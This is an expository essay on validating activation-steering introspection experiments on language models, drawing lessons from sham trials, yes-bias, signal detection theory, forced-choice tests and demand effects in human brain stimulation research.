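# Lessons from brain stimulation studies for validating activation steering experiments

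## Stimulate, then ask: the two kinds of experiment

Brain stimulation means passing electric current into brain tissue through electrodes, or inducing a current there from outside the skull. Neurosurgeons have stimulated the brains of awake patients since the 1930s, and these patients can describe what they feel, such as a tingling hand, a taste or a wave of anxiety. Activation steering comes from research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. A researcher alters the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text, usually to push its output towards a topic or behaviour.

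In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, steered a model by adding the internal pattern for a word such as "bread" to its processing, then asked whether it detected an injected thought. Ben Brubaker, in Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), likened this to "targeted digital neurosurgery". The evidence is also similar to that from brain stimulation, because in both experiments only the researcher knows what the intervention was, and the result is what the subject says.

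That makes both experiments easy to misread. A report may come from what the experimenter led the subject to expect, from a habit of answering yes, from invention, or from the intervention acting on the answer itself. Researchers have had some ninety years to run into these problems with brain stimulation, but only about one with injecting concepts into models. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviewed that first year of results and called them "fairly messy". He concluded that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection, though outsiders cannot directly test the most plausible candidates, which are held by the leading companies.

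### Current in the brain

Surgeons stimulate the brain to find tissue that the patient needs for speech or movement. A tumour may lie against this tissue, whose exact position differs from person to person. In an awake craniotomy, the surgical team opens the skull, keeps the patient awake for the key part of the operation, and applies a brief current to each spot before cutting it. *Advances in Preoperative and Intraoperative Technologies for Safe Resection of Gliomas* (2025) explains that the surgeon should spare the spot if the current produces a response or disrupts what the patient is doing. Current on the motor strip makes a limb move, and current on a language area can stop speech, so the patient typically counts aloud or names pictures during the operation. *Intraoperative Neuromonitoring During Resection of Gliomas Involving Eloquent Areas* (2021) describes a procedure in which a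 picture appears for four seconds after each stimulus and the patient names it at once.

Most of this has little to do with introspection. When a patient fails to name a picture, the surgeon learns something about the tissue without the patient describing any inner state. The richer reports come mainly from people with epilepsy. Surgeons considering removing the tissue where seizures start may first implant thin electrodes to find it. While the electrodes are in place, the clinical team can pass current between neighbouring contacts and ask what the patient notices.

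In *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues (2026) report sessions of this kind with 50 patients at Stanford. They stimulated the insula, a region of cortex folded beneath the brain's outer surface, with 50 pulses a second for one to four seconds. They raised the current step by step, staying below the level that triggers after-discharges (abnormal electrical activity that outlasts the stimulus). The patient sat upright in bed facing a camera, with no investigator in direct view, and was told to report any sensation. Patients reported feeling something at 51 percent of sites. They described tingling, heat, pain, tastes, nausea and "waves of energy" in the body, and five described anxiety.

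Some reports are much harder to classify. In *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*, Lyu, Allen and colleagues (2026) stimulated 660 sites on the inner surfaces of the two hemispheres in 63 patients and asked for a description immediately after each stimulation. Some patients felt that they were floating in space. Stimulation further forward could cause foreboding along with a feeling of being able to handle whatever was coming. The same procedure might produce nothing a few millimetres from such a site.

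Both teams based their evidence on the pattern of a patient's reports over many trials, rather than accepting a single report as sufficient. They mixed in sham trials, which run exactly like real ones but with no current. They kept a report only if it came with real current and not with sham, came back when they stimulated the same site again, and grew stronger as the current increased.

Researchers can also stimulate the brains of healthy volunteers without opening the skull. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a coil held against the head carries a short, strong pulse of current, and its magnetic field induces a current in the cortex underneath. Over the motor cortex this can make a thumb twitch, and over the visual cortex it can produce a brief flash of light. Other methods send a weak current between electrodes on the scalp, which makes neurons somewhat more or less ready to fire but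 seldom makes them fire. Surgeons also use magnetic stimulation. In *Navigated repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation as preoperative assessment* (2020), a team in Nagoya paired it with direct stimulation during awake surgery in 61 patients. Stimulation from outside the skull is less precise than an implanted electrode and harder to hide. The coil clicks and taps the scalp, and scalp electrodes can itch, so a volunteer may know that something has happened before any effect on the brain occurs.

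### A vector in the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from the token's current numbers and those of earlier tokens, then adds it to the token's numbers. Engineers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

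The numbers at each layer are the model's activations. They carry a great deal of information about what the model is computing, but, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out, a person looking at the raw lists can make nothing of them. A researcher can still find the part that goes with a given concept by comparison: record the activations while the model processes text about the concept, record them again for neutral text, and subtract. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, write the step as

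v = a(concept) − a(baseline)

where each *a* is a list of activations. The subtraction removes whatever the two recordings share, such as the grammar of the request or the fact that a reply is due. The difference, *v*, is the steering vector. To use it, the researcher adds it back at a chosen layer while the model processes some other text:

h′ = h + αv

Here *h* is the model's activation without steering, *h′* is the activation with steering, and *α* sets the strength. If activations had only three numbers, with h = (2, 0, 1), v = (0, 1, −1) and α = 2, then h′ would be (2, 2, −1). Every later layer then computes from the altered numbers.

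Steering strength, *α*, matters much like current does in brain stimulation. If *α* is too small, there is no visible effect. At a moderate *α* the model's writing drifts towards the concept, and at a large one the text becomes incoherent. Too much current similarly sets off after-discharges in the brain, so experimenters in both fields have to look for a usable range between no effect and breakdown.

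### Lindsey's experiment

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested nine publicly released Claude models, of which Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were the most capable at the time. In his version of the experiment, which he calls concept injection, he steers a model with the vector of a known concept and then asks the model about it.

In the prompt, the user claims to be an interpretability researcher (someone who studies the internal workings of models) who has access to the model's network and can inject "thoughts" into its mind. The user says they will do so on half of the trials and use the other half as controls. The model's reply in the transcript is "Ok." The user then announces the first trial and asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" If the model does, it is supposed to say what the thought is about. The injection starts just before the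 line announcing the trial and continues through every token of the answer. In the Stanford sessions, by contrast, the current ran for a few seconds at most, and Lyu and colleagues asked for the description after it had stopped.

Lindsey chose 50 random words as concepts, including dust, secrecy and poetry. He asked the model to "Tell me about" each word and recorded the activations at the last token before its reply. He then subtracted the average activations for 100 other words, which gave him one vector for each of the 50 concepts. He tested layers spread evenly through each model at strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and ran 50 trials for every combination of model, layer and strength.

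A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored the answers. A successful answer had to be coherent, claim to detect an injected thought, and name the concept or something close to it, and the claim could not come after the concept word. Answers that opened with the concept word failed, as did those that began by denying any injected thought, moved on to the concept and then reversed the denial. The order matters because a model can read its own output. If it has already written "amphitheaters" for no reason, it can infer from the text that something is off, as any reader could.

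At the best setting, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about one trial in five, and Opus 4 did about as well. The best layer was about two thirds of the way through the model, and strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. On 100 sham trials, which used the same prompt but no vector, none of the public models claimed to detect anything. This comparison is, if anything, strict on the model, because a success required both detection and correct identification, while any yes on a sham trial would have counted as a false alarm.

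The one-in-five figure comes from the best cell of a search and rests on about ten successes in 50 trials. The highest of many noisy results tends to overstate the true rate. But Lindsey later ran a variant of the prompt on Opus 4.1, and the model succeeded in 18 percent of 50 trials, so the effect doesn't look like luck. Steering pulls the model towards talking about the concept, and claiming to detect a thought might simply be the easiest way to do so. The variant also addressed this worry by inviting the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and the rate hardly changed.

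The model still failed in four trials out of five. At low strength, it usually denied detecting anything. Sometimes the denial itself clearly showed the injection's influence, as with the vector for "ocean": "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strength, the model stopped answering the question at all. With "vegetables" it produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Lindsey calls this regime "brain damage".

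Lindsey sets four criteria for counting a success as introspection. The model's description of its state must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that it depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. This influence must be internal and not run through text the model has already written. Finally, the description must rest on what Lindsey calls a metacognitive representation, which means the model must represent the fact that it is in the state and describe that, instead of turning the state directly into words.

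Lindsey's example for the fourth criterion is a model whose neurons are stimulated so that it tends to say "love". Asked what it is thinking about, the model begins "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and the stimulation then makes it say "love". The sentence is accurate, grounded and internal, yet nothing in the model recognised the state before the word came out. This is why Lindsey asks whether there is an injected thought before asking what it is. Steering a model towards "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely, but there is no obvious reason for it to make "yes" more likely. He treats a "yes" as indirect evidence for the fourth criterion and states that he has not demonstrated it directly.

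Other researchers have since found versions of the effect in open-weight models, which anyone can download. Lederman and Mahowald found it in two very large models, and *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports it in a smaller Qwen model. The Qwen model denies the injection in its written answers, but its internal layers contain signs of detection.

### The inference both experiments share

Take away the electrodes and the vectors, and the same short argument remains:

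1. The intervention puts the subject into a known internal state.
2. The subject gives a report.
3. The report varies with the state, appearing when the state is present and not when it is absent.
4. So the report draws on the state.

Each step in this reasoning can fail, though the reasoning is natural when a patient reports heat in the hand when one site is stimulated, more heat at a higher current, and nothing on sham trials.

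**The known state.** Strictly speaking, the experimenter knows the intervention and infers the state. Electrical current can spread into neighbouring fibres. Lyu and colleagues used pulses a fifth as long as those in an earlier study of the same region, partly to limit this spread, but still found that a site's connections to the insula helped determine whether stimulating it produced a report. So what the patient describes probably involves more than the tissue under the electrode. In a model, the researcher knows the vector exactly but not everything it represents in the model, which Lindsey lists among his limitations.

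A model may also answer yes because steering disturbed it in some general way, as any sufficiently odd input might. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their internal states from manipulation of the text they were reading. A yes may then mean only that something is unusual, which is true but much less specific than "I detect a thought about bread".

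Sjöberg (2022), in *Brain stimulation and elicited memories*, separates three stages in the reports of patients who seem to recall something under stimulation, as some of the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield's patients did. A mental event occurs, the patient attributes it to a source, and the patient puts the result into words. An error in the second stage is a source error. For instance, the current might produce something like a sound, and the patient might take it for a remembered voice. The patient would be sincerely reporting a real event but would be wrong about its source.

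The subject may also confabulate, filling a gap with an account that has no basis in the state, though other parts of the report may still be accurate. Opus 4.1 correctly detected a vector for text in capital letters and linked it to shouting, then added that the thought seemed "overly intense" and stood out unnaturally. Lindsey can check the detection and the topic, but he warns that the rest may be embellishment, which the prompt probably encouraged.

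A report can vary with the state because both vary with something else. If a surgeon leans forward on real trials but not on sham ones, a patient may respond to the surgeon. When cues about the experimenter's expectations change a subject's answers, psychologists call it a demand effect, and it is a serious problem at the bedside. In Lindsey's design, real and sham trials contain the same text, so the model can't learn from the prompt which kind of trial it is in, and suggestion alone can't produce the gap between one in five and none in a hundred. Suggestion can still shape the answer once the injection has disturbed something, because the prompt has already supplied an explanation for anything odd.

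Yes-bias is a more serious problem here because the intervention can cause it. If injection makes a model more likely to say yes to any question, and ordinary steering makes it more likely to mention bread, the model can say "Yes, I detect an injected thought about bread" without detecting anything. That answer would pass all of Lindsey's scoring rules. Naming the right concept doesn't rule this out, since steering alone would produce the word. To test for a yes-bias, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether most spiders have six legs. Injection did not make the model say yes more often. A general yes-bias is therefore unlikely in Opus 4.1, but the model could still have a bias that appears only when the question resembles the one about injected thoughts.

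Even with a known state, a sincere report and clean variation, showing that an intervention caused a report doesn't establish that the report draws on the state. When current on the motor strip lifts a patient's arm, the movement follows the current closely, but nobody would say that the arm is reporting on the cortex. An intervention can act on speech in the same way, as in the "love" example. Philosophers and researchers call it causal bypassing when an intervention produces a correct report by a route that avoids the state in question. More trials don't help, because an intervention that acts directly on the report will produce the right answer every time. The experimenter needs some way to tell which route produced the answer.

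If the inference holds, it establishes that information about an internal state reached a report, but not that the subject feels anything. That question seldom comes up with patients, because everyone already accepts that they have experiences and doubts only how well they describe them, but there is no such agreement about models. Lindsey writes that one could arguably read his results as evidence for a form of access consciousness, meaning that information is available for reasoning and report, but that they do not bear directly on phenomenal consciousness, or raw experience. In a few of his transcripts, Opus 4.1 describes an emotional reaction to the injected concept, but his experiment cannot check whether there was one.

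## Sham trials and the bias towards saying yes

A patient who expects to feel something may report a faint tingle when no current is flowing, and a language model whose prompt describes injected thoughts may report one when no vector has been added. Researchers measure how often these false alarms happen by running sham trials, in which they leave out the current or the vector.

Sham trials control well for expectation and guesswork, because these affect real and sham trials alike. They can't reveal a bias that the intervention itself causes, because that bias is absent from sham trials. This kind of bias has turned out to be the harder problem with models.

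### Hits, false alarms and d′

The hit rate, H, is the share of real trials on which the subject reports a change. The false-alarm rate, F, is the same share for sham trials. Neither rate is very informative alone, because both depend on how readily the subject says yes. A patient who always says yes has a perfect hit rate, while a cautious patient may feel most of the stimulations but report only the clearest.

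Signal detection theory, which psychologists took over from radar engineers, separates how well a subject can tell the two kinds of trial apart from how readily the subject says yes. It assumes that every trial gives the subject some amount of evidence, that this amount varies from trial to trial along a bell curve, and that the intervention shifts the curve upwards. The subject says yes whenever the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion. The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′ (d-prime):

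d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent about −1. A subject with 69 percent hits and 31 percent false alarms has a d′ of 1, and so does a subject with 16 percent hits and 2.3 percent false alarms. They are equally good at detecting the intervention, but the second is much more reluctant to report it.

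Now take 20 hits in 100 real trials and no false alarms in 100 sham trials, which is close to what Lindsey found for Opus 4.1. The formula breaks down at zero, because z(0) is minus infinity. The usual correction adds half a report to each count and one trial to each total:

H = 20.5 / 101 = 0.203, so z(H) = −0.83

F = 0.5 / 101 = 0.005, so z(F) = −2.58

d′ = −0.83 + 2.58 = 1.75

That is a respectable score, but it depends heavily on the observed false-alarm rate being zero. If the true rate were 3 percent, 100 sham trials would still produce no false alarms about one time in twenty. With F at 3 percent and H at 20 percent, d′ falls to about 1.0. As a rule of thumb, zero false alarms in n trials is consistent with a true rate as high as about 3/n.

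Lederman and Mahowald also had no false alarms, but they ran only 30 sham trials on their Qwen model and 50 on their Llama model, so the true rates could still be as high as roughly 10 and 6 percent. In their main experiment alone, they ran 61,575 trials with injection on Qwen. More sham trials would have taken little compute, but they would have measured the false alarm rate for only one prompt, because each sham trial repeats the same text and differs only in the random choice of words in the answer. With a model, researchers can also read off the probability of a yes directly, without sampling answers.

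### Sham at the bedside

The Stanford studies of the insula and the cingulate show good practice with patients. For the insula, Parvizi and colleagues used a stimulator with a built-in sham function, which delivered trials at 0 milliamps that the patient could not tell from real ones by any outward sign. The team scattered these sham trials at random through each session and set the site, current and condition silently. The patient couldn't see the neurologist watching the computer or the second observer writing down the settings, which mattered because either could have given the condition away. Someone who knew neither the aims of the study nor the settings later transcribed the recordings word for word.

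In the cingulate study, Lyu and colleagues included sham trials "when clinically feasible", since the sessions exist to plan surgery. They describe reports under sham as very rare, at 3 of 1,837 trials, but don't make clear whether 1,837 is the number of sham trials or of all trials. If it is the number of sham trials, the false-alarm rate is about 0.16 percent. Otherwise, the rate is higher by an unknown amount.

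Neither team calculates d′. Both use sham trials only to filter out unreliable reports. This makes the resulting maps trustworthy, but it also means they don't show how often patients raise false alarms.

Sham trials can't show whether the current itself makes patients readier to report something, but both studies include data that can, although neither team collected them for this purpose. At the front end of the insula, 81 of 93 sites produced no report. The current at these silent sites was about as strong as at the responsive ones, with medians of 4 and 3 milliamps. In the cingulate study, too, the strength of the current did not differ significantly between silent and responsive sites, some of which were within 5 millimetres of each other. If current in the brain generally made people say yes, the silent sites should have produced reports as well.

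Where patients felt the sensations is further evidence against a bias towards saying yes. When patients felt a sensation on one side of the body after stimulation of the back part of the insula, it was on the side opposite the stimulation in 99.2 percent of cases. This fits the brain's wiring, in which each hemisphere mostly serves the opposite side of the body. Patients who were merely inclined to say yes would not have named the correct side so consistently.

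### Sham from outside the skull

A fair sham is much harder to arrange when the brain is stimulated through the skull. A magnetic coil clicks and taps, so a convincing sham coil has to imitate both.

Weak currents through scalp electrodes are quieter, but people can still feel them. *No effects of the theta-frequency transcranial electrical stimulation* (Ociepka, Chinta and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such currents improve working memory. Each of the 62 volunteers had three sessions in random order, one with stimulation at the front of the head, one with stimulation further back, and one sham. In the real sessions the current ran for 20 minutes, including a 30-second build-up and a 30-second fade. The sham session included only the build-up and the fade, so that it would start with the same sensations.

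Afterwards the volunteers rated any unpleasant experience from 0 to 10. The sham session averaged 2.4, higher than stimulation further back (1.7) but lower than frontal stimulation (3.5). People mentioned tingling, heat, pain and even "current flow". Across all sessions, only about a quarter of the ratings were zero.

The order makes more sense if we separate the sham sessions by electrode position. Sham averaged 2.9 for the half of the volunteers who had it at the front and 1.9 for the half who had it further back. Neither average differed significantly from that of real stimulation at the same place. What people felt depended mainly on where the electrodes sat and on how prone they were to report such things.

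This helps in a memory experiment, because volunteers who feel much the same in both conditions will find it hard to guess which one they are in. It would be a serious problem in an experiment that asks people whether they notice the stimulation. Someone who says yes could be reporting a sensation on the skin, and a sham that feels like real stimulation would produce many false alarms. Sham and real trials also have to use the same electrode positions. Otherwise, a difference between them could come from the position rather than the current.

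Sham trials are cleaner for models than for people receiving brain stimulation from outside the skull, because a model has no scalp to feel the stimulation and its real and sham trials contain the same text. Any difference between the two conditions must therefore come from the vector, though the vector could cause it in more than one way.

### When the injection causes the yes

A model that detects nothing could still have the d′ of 1.75 found in the worked example. Suppose injection disturbs the model so that it says yes to a fifth of the questions it would normally answer with no, whatever they are about. When asked about injected thoughts, it would say yes on 20 of 100 real trials and on none of 100 sham trials, which gives the same d′.

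The formula goes wrong here because it assumes that the subject applies the same criterion on both kinds of trial, but in this model the injection has moved the criterion without changing the evidence. Running thousands more sham trials would only make the misleading figure more precise. Instead of removing the injection, as a sham trial does, the researcher has to keep it and change the question.

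Lindsey did this with his 20 unrelated questions and found no rise in yes answers. Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy?*, objects that counting answers is too crude. A model works out the probability of each possible next token from a raw score called a logit. Let D be the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". If those are the only two options, then

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D))

For a question with an obvious answer, such as whether the Earth is flat, D might be −8, which makes the probability of a yes about 0.03 percent. Suppose injection adds 3 to D. The probability rises to 0.7 percent, so the answer is still almost always no. If D starts at −1 for the question about injected thoughts, adding 3 raises the probability from 27 to 88 percent. Someone counting answers would see a large effect on the question about injected thoughts and almost none on the other, although injection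 changed D by the same amount for both.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found such an equal push in a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They injected a vector while the model read a sentence and asked whether it had detected a thought there. After they adjusted for the model's usual preference for no, detection looked almost perfect, at 97.3 percent in the best setting, against 50 percent by chance. The injection moved D by 3.19 on this question and by 3.22 on factual questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999, and nothing remained after subtracting one from the other.

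The 97 percent is also less impressive because the model still preferred no on average after the push. D started at −3.96 and rose by 3.19.

Sridharan ran a similar comparison on 14 open-weight models from five families, using 50 concepts, seven depths and five strengths. He subtracted the shift on factual questions from the shift on the detection question. If injection specifically made models report injected thoughts, the difference should have been clearly positive. The average difference was 0.013, with a confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.16.

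That average hides large differences between models. The smallest Qwen scored +4.14 and a small Llama +3.27, while an OLMo model scored −2.79 and a larger Qwen −2.83. The positive scores may not mean that a few models detect the injection, because whatever produces the negative scores, which nobody would interpret as a reverse kind of introspection, might produce the positive ones too.

Sridharan's explanation is that injection makes models less confident in their answers. The further D was from zero before the injection, the more the injection tended to pull it towards zero. The correct answer to every factual question was no, so this loss of confidence would look like a bias towards yes.

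To separate a yes-bias from a loss of confidence, he reversed the questions. He asked "Is the Earth round?" and, in place of the detection question, "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" A yes-bias should push the answer about the Earth further towards yes, while a loss of confidence should push it towards no. Several models moved towards no, including the largest Qwen, but others didn't. One Gemma model moved towards yes on both kinds of question. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen became less sure about obvious facts, yet more inclined to say that an injected trial was a control trial. The pull towards zero is clearer across individual questions than across models, and Sridharan admits that he can't explain all the exceptions.

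He also tried a comparison in which every trial contains an injection. The question names a concept, such as "oceans", and the researcher injects either that concept or a very different one, such as "masquerades". Any general push towards yes affects both conditions, so it cancels out. None of the 14 models was significantly more likely to answer yes when the concepts matched. This is evidence against the models identifying which concept was injected, but a model that detects only that something is wrong would also fail the test.

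One of the researchers behind *Latent Introspection* replied that Sridharan had left the vector on while the model answered, which adds noise to the logits he was measuring. Their team injects the concept into an earlier part of the conversation and turns it off before the model answers. With this method, *Latent Introspection* reports that accurate background information about introspection in AI raised the model's sensitivity to injection from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percent. If the information had only made the model more willing to say yes, false positives should have risen much more.

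The objection is reasonable but not decisive, because an injection leaves traces in what the model has stored about earlier text, and those traces could also bias its answers. Lederman and Mahowald found that detection in their Qwen model hardly changed when they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. So noise during the answer probably doesn't make that model say yes, but a disturbance left over from the prompt still could.

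### Control questions under injection

A question about the shape of the Earth is shorter than a question about injected thoughts, has a more obvious answer, and comes without a story about a researcher who can alter the model. The model might be biased towards saying yes only when that story is present.

Lederman and Mahowald looked for both kinds of bias. They first repeated Lindsey's control on their two large models, with 15,000 injected trials for each. Most answers stayed at no, with some odd exceptions. Qwen answered yes on 22.7 percent of trials when asked if it had a special interest in fruits, and Llama answered yes on 11.2 percent when asked if snakes have eyelids. In the logits, injection at most layers left the balance between yes and no unchanged or shifted it further towards no, the opposite of what Hahami and colleagues found in the small Llama. A bias in one model is therefore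 weak evidence of the same bias in another, so each model needs its own control.

They then kept the wording of the injection experiment, including the statement that half of the trials would be controls, but changed what it was about. In one version, the researcher claims to be able to give the model the feeling of having hands. In another, the model must judge whether Donald Trump is injecting thoughts into a cow. The right answer is always no, and without injection Qwen always answered no to the cow question.

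With injection at layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen said that it could feel hands on 29 percent of trials and that Trump was injecting thoughts into the cow on 16.3 percent. So injection biases this model towards saying yes, and ordinary factual questions mostly don't reveal that bias.

Qwen still said yes more often to the original question. At layer 30 it claimed to detect an injected thought on 53.9 percent of trials, averaged over all strengths. How impressive this is depends on what one counts as a false alarm:

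| Comparison | Yes answers | d′ for a hit rate of 53.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Question about injected thoughts, no injection | 0 of 30 | 2.2 |
| Question about Trump and the cow, with injection | 16.3% | 1.1 |
| Question about feeling hands, with injection | 29% | 0.65 |

These values are rough because the hit rate is an average over strengths, while both control rates come from strength 6 alone. Even so, the apparent sensitivity falls by more than two thirds when the hit rate is compared with the rate for the question about hands instead of the rate for sham trials.

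Lederman and Mahowald think the remaining gap reflects some genuine access to internal states. They point out that the model affirms plausible claims more readily than absurd ones, and that a researcher really can inject a vector. But a bias towards saying yes could produce the same pattern. If injection makes the model more likely to say yes, the effect should appear first on the most believable claim, which among these questions is the one about injected thoughts.

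Another control uses a question closer in plausibility to the original. The model reads a transcript of the experiment with another model and is asked, without evidence either way, whether the researcher injected a thought into that other model. At many layers, when the researchers injected a vector into the model answering the question, it answered yes about the other model as often as it did about itself. Its yes answers about itself at those layers are therefore very weak evidence that it detected the injection.

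At layers 20 to 35 and strengths 5 and 6, the model still said yes clearly more often when asked about itself than when asked about the other model, and Lederman and Mahowald concentrated on these settings in later experiments. In an earlier version of their paper, they took this gap as evidence of "direct access", meaning that the model consults its own state rather than inferring it. They later lost confidence in this interpretation because the prompt about the other model, which included a transcript, was also much longer. When they wrote an equally long prompt about the model itself, yes answers at the early layers fell to about the level of those for the other model. When they wrote a short prompt about another model, yes answers rose sharply, though they often remained significantly below those for the original question.

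This considerably weakens the result, but some advantage for questions about the model itself remains in a limited range of layers. Its size depends on the length and form of the prompt, which have nothing to do with introspection. A control question should therefore match the real one in length, layout and plausibility. Ideally, the model should also be about equally likely to answer no to either question before any injection.

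### Making the subject choose

Psychologists also deal with a yes-bias by using forced-choice tests, in which the intervention is present on every trial and the subject has to say where or when it occurred. A typical version has two intervals, with current in only one of them, and the patient must pick one even if it feels like a guess. Saying yes more readily doesn't improve the score, because yes isn't one of the answers. Murphey and colleagues used forced choice in 2009 to study whether patients could detect current in different visual areas. The method also distinguishes patients who can't detect the current from those who notice a faint flash but hesitate to mention it.

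With two options, chance is 50 percent. A subject who always picks the first interval also scores 50 percent if the experimenter delivers the current in that interval on half of the trials. For a subject who favours neither option, d′ is √2 × z(proportion correct).

After their yes-or-no test failed, Hahami and colleagues gave the same small Llama two tests of this kind. In one, they injected a vector into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which sentence had the stronger injection. They then swapped the strengths and asked again, so that any preference for a sentence's position or subject would cancel out. With the injection at layer 3 and strengths of 3 and 7, the model was right 83 percent of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.3. With strengths of 2 and 6, it was right 73 percent of the time. When they injected at layer 15 or later, it did no better than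 chance.

In the other test, the model saw ten sentences and had to say which one contained the injection. The researchers moved the vector through all ten positions, so each sentence was the right answer once and chance was 10 percent. The model reached 88 percent with the injection at layer 2, and 65 percent at layer 4 with a stronger vector, but fell to chance or below from layer 11 on. The 88 and 65 percent scores are the best from a search over many settings, so they probably overstate the model's accuracy a little, but each is based on 500 answers and is far above chance.

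The model's yes-or-no answers contained no information about the injection beyond a general push towards yes, yet the same model could usually point to the right sentence. A researcher who ran only the yes-or-no test would have concluded that the information never reached the model's output.

*Introspection via localization* (Godet, 2025) ran a similar test with five sentences on many open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters. Godet wrote the start of the answer: "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE". The model only had to supply the number, so a bias towards saying yes could not affect the result. Models with about a billion parameters already did better than the 20 percent expected by chance, and larger ones did better still. A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters got 98 percent right when the injection was at layer 18 of 62, although that figure comes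 from only 50 answers.

Godet argues that there is "no way to fake high accuracy on this task". His design does rule out some ways of faking it, since a vector that made the model say "3" whichever sentence it was injected into would be right only one time in five. A reader raised a subtler possibility, that the vector might mark the injected sentence as the answer to any question. Godet then used the same injections but asked the models which sentence they preferred, and they chose the injected one no more often than chance.

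However, another reader asked the models which sentence was the most abstract, and several picked the injected sentence at least as accurately as they had with the original question. Godet had made his vectors from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so the vectors may well have carried something like abstractness. A model could then find the right sentence by reading all five and choosing the one that seemed odd, without treating the oddness as a fact about itself.

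The difference in layers also suggests that the two kinds of experiment may measure different abilities. At layer 2, a model has barely begun to process the words, and adding a vector to a sentence's tokens there is not very different from changing the sentence. Lindsey's best results came from about two thirds of the way through the model, where the forced-choice tests on the small Llama found nothing. Hahami and colleagues attribute their results to the general mechanisms that models use to track what stands out in a text, and see no need for a special one for introspection.

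Forced choice also doesn't test whether the model can detect that an injection occurred, which the yes-or-no question was meant to measure. By asking where the injection is, the researcher has already told the model that there is one. A high score shows that information about the injection can guide an answer, but not whether the model would have noticed anything without being told.

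## Suggestion and demand: what the subject has been told to expect

Before the first trial of an injection experiment, the researcher usually tells the model that someone can put thoughts into its mind. Patients and volunteers likewise know what the electrodes or the coil are for. This knowledge can produce a report through suggestion, where the expectation changes the subject's experience or internal state and the report describes something real, or through demand, where the expectation changes only the answer.

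Suppose a neurologist tells a patient to expect tingling in the left hand, then runs a sham trial, and the patient reports tingling. People who pay close attention to a hand often notice faint sensations, so the patient may really have felt a tingle. Or the patient may have felt nothing unusual and given the answer the neurologist seemed to want. The patient's report would be the same either way, and asking "Are you sure?" would only give the patient another hint.

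In a sham trial, a subject may feel something because they expect to (suggestion), or say they feel something because they think the researcher expects it (demand). Researchers count both kinds of report as false alarms. This is enough to test whether the current had an effect, but not to learn what the reports reveal about the subject's state.

Suggestion and demand can also start from the same cue. In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a volunteer's hidden hand in time with a visible rubber one, and many volunteers report that the rubber hand feels like their own. Peter Lush and colleagues found in 2020 that people who respond strongly to suggestion report a stronger illusion. The researchers think people can unknowingly produce a genuine experience to fit what a situation calls for, and they don't think these volunteers are pretending.

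Researchers measure this trait by giving people a series of suggestions, such as that there is a sweet taste in their mouth, and counting how many take effect. But the count relies largely on what people report, so someone who is merely eager to please could also score high.

### Obliging subjects

The psychiatrist Martin Orne coined the term "demand characteristics" for the cues from which subjects work out what an experimenter hopes to find. His paper *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) showed how far people will go to be good subjects. He gave volunteers about 2,000 sheets of random digits and told them to add up neighbouring numbers until he came back. He wanted a task so pointless that people would soon refuse to continue, but the experimenter gave up first, after five and a half hours.

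Orne (1979), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, described the subject as an active participant whose view of the whole situation can strongly affect the results. An experimenter can't remove every cue, because knowing that one is in an experiment is already a cue. Surgeons' leading questions are also cues, and they are especially a problem when patients report memories.

An experimenter can find out how much the cues produce on their own. In his research on hypnosis, Orne added a group of people who barely respond to hypnosis and asked them to act as if they did. According to the website Hypnosis and Suggestion (2014), these people should be as keen to please as anyone else, so demand can't explain a difference between them and the hypnotised group. If the two groups behave alike, demand could have produced the behaviour, but the hypnotised people may still have had the experience that the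 others only acted out.

### Machines that did nothing

The neuroscientist Michael Persinger reported that weak magnetic fields from a device now called the God helmet could make people sense an invisible presence. According to such reports, up to 80 percent of people could have the experience, although the fields were about a million times weaker than those used in ordinary magnetic stimulation.

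Granqvist, Fredrikson and colleagues (2005), in *Sensed presence and mystical experiences are predicted by suggestibility*, tested the claim in a double-blind experiment on 89 volunteers, some of whom received a sham field. They also measured three traits that they took as signs of suggestibility: a tendency to become absorbed in experiences, signs of abnormal activity in the temporal lobes, and a "new age" lifestyle. These traits predicted who would report a presence or a mystical experience. The magnetic field had no detectable effect, even on the most suggestible volunteers.

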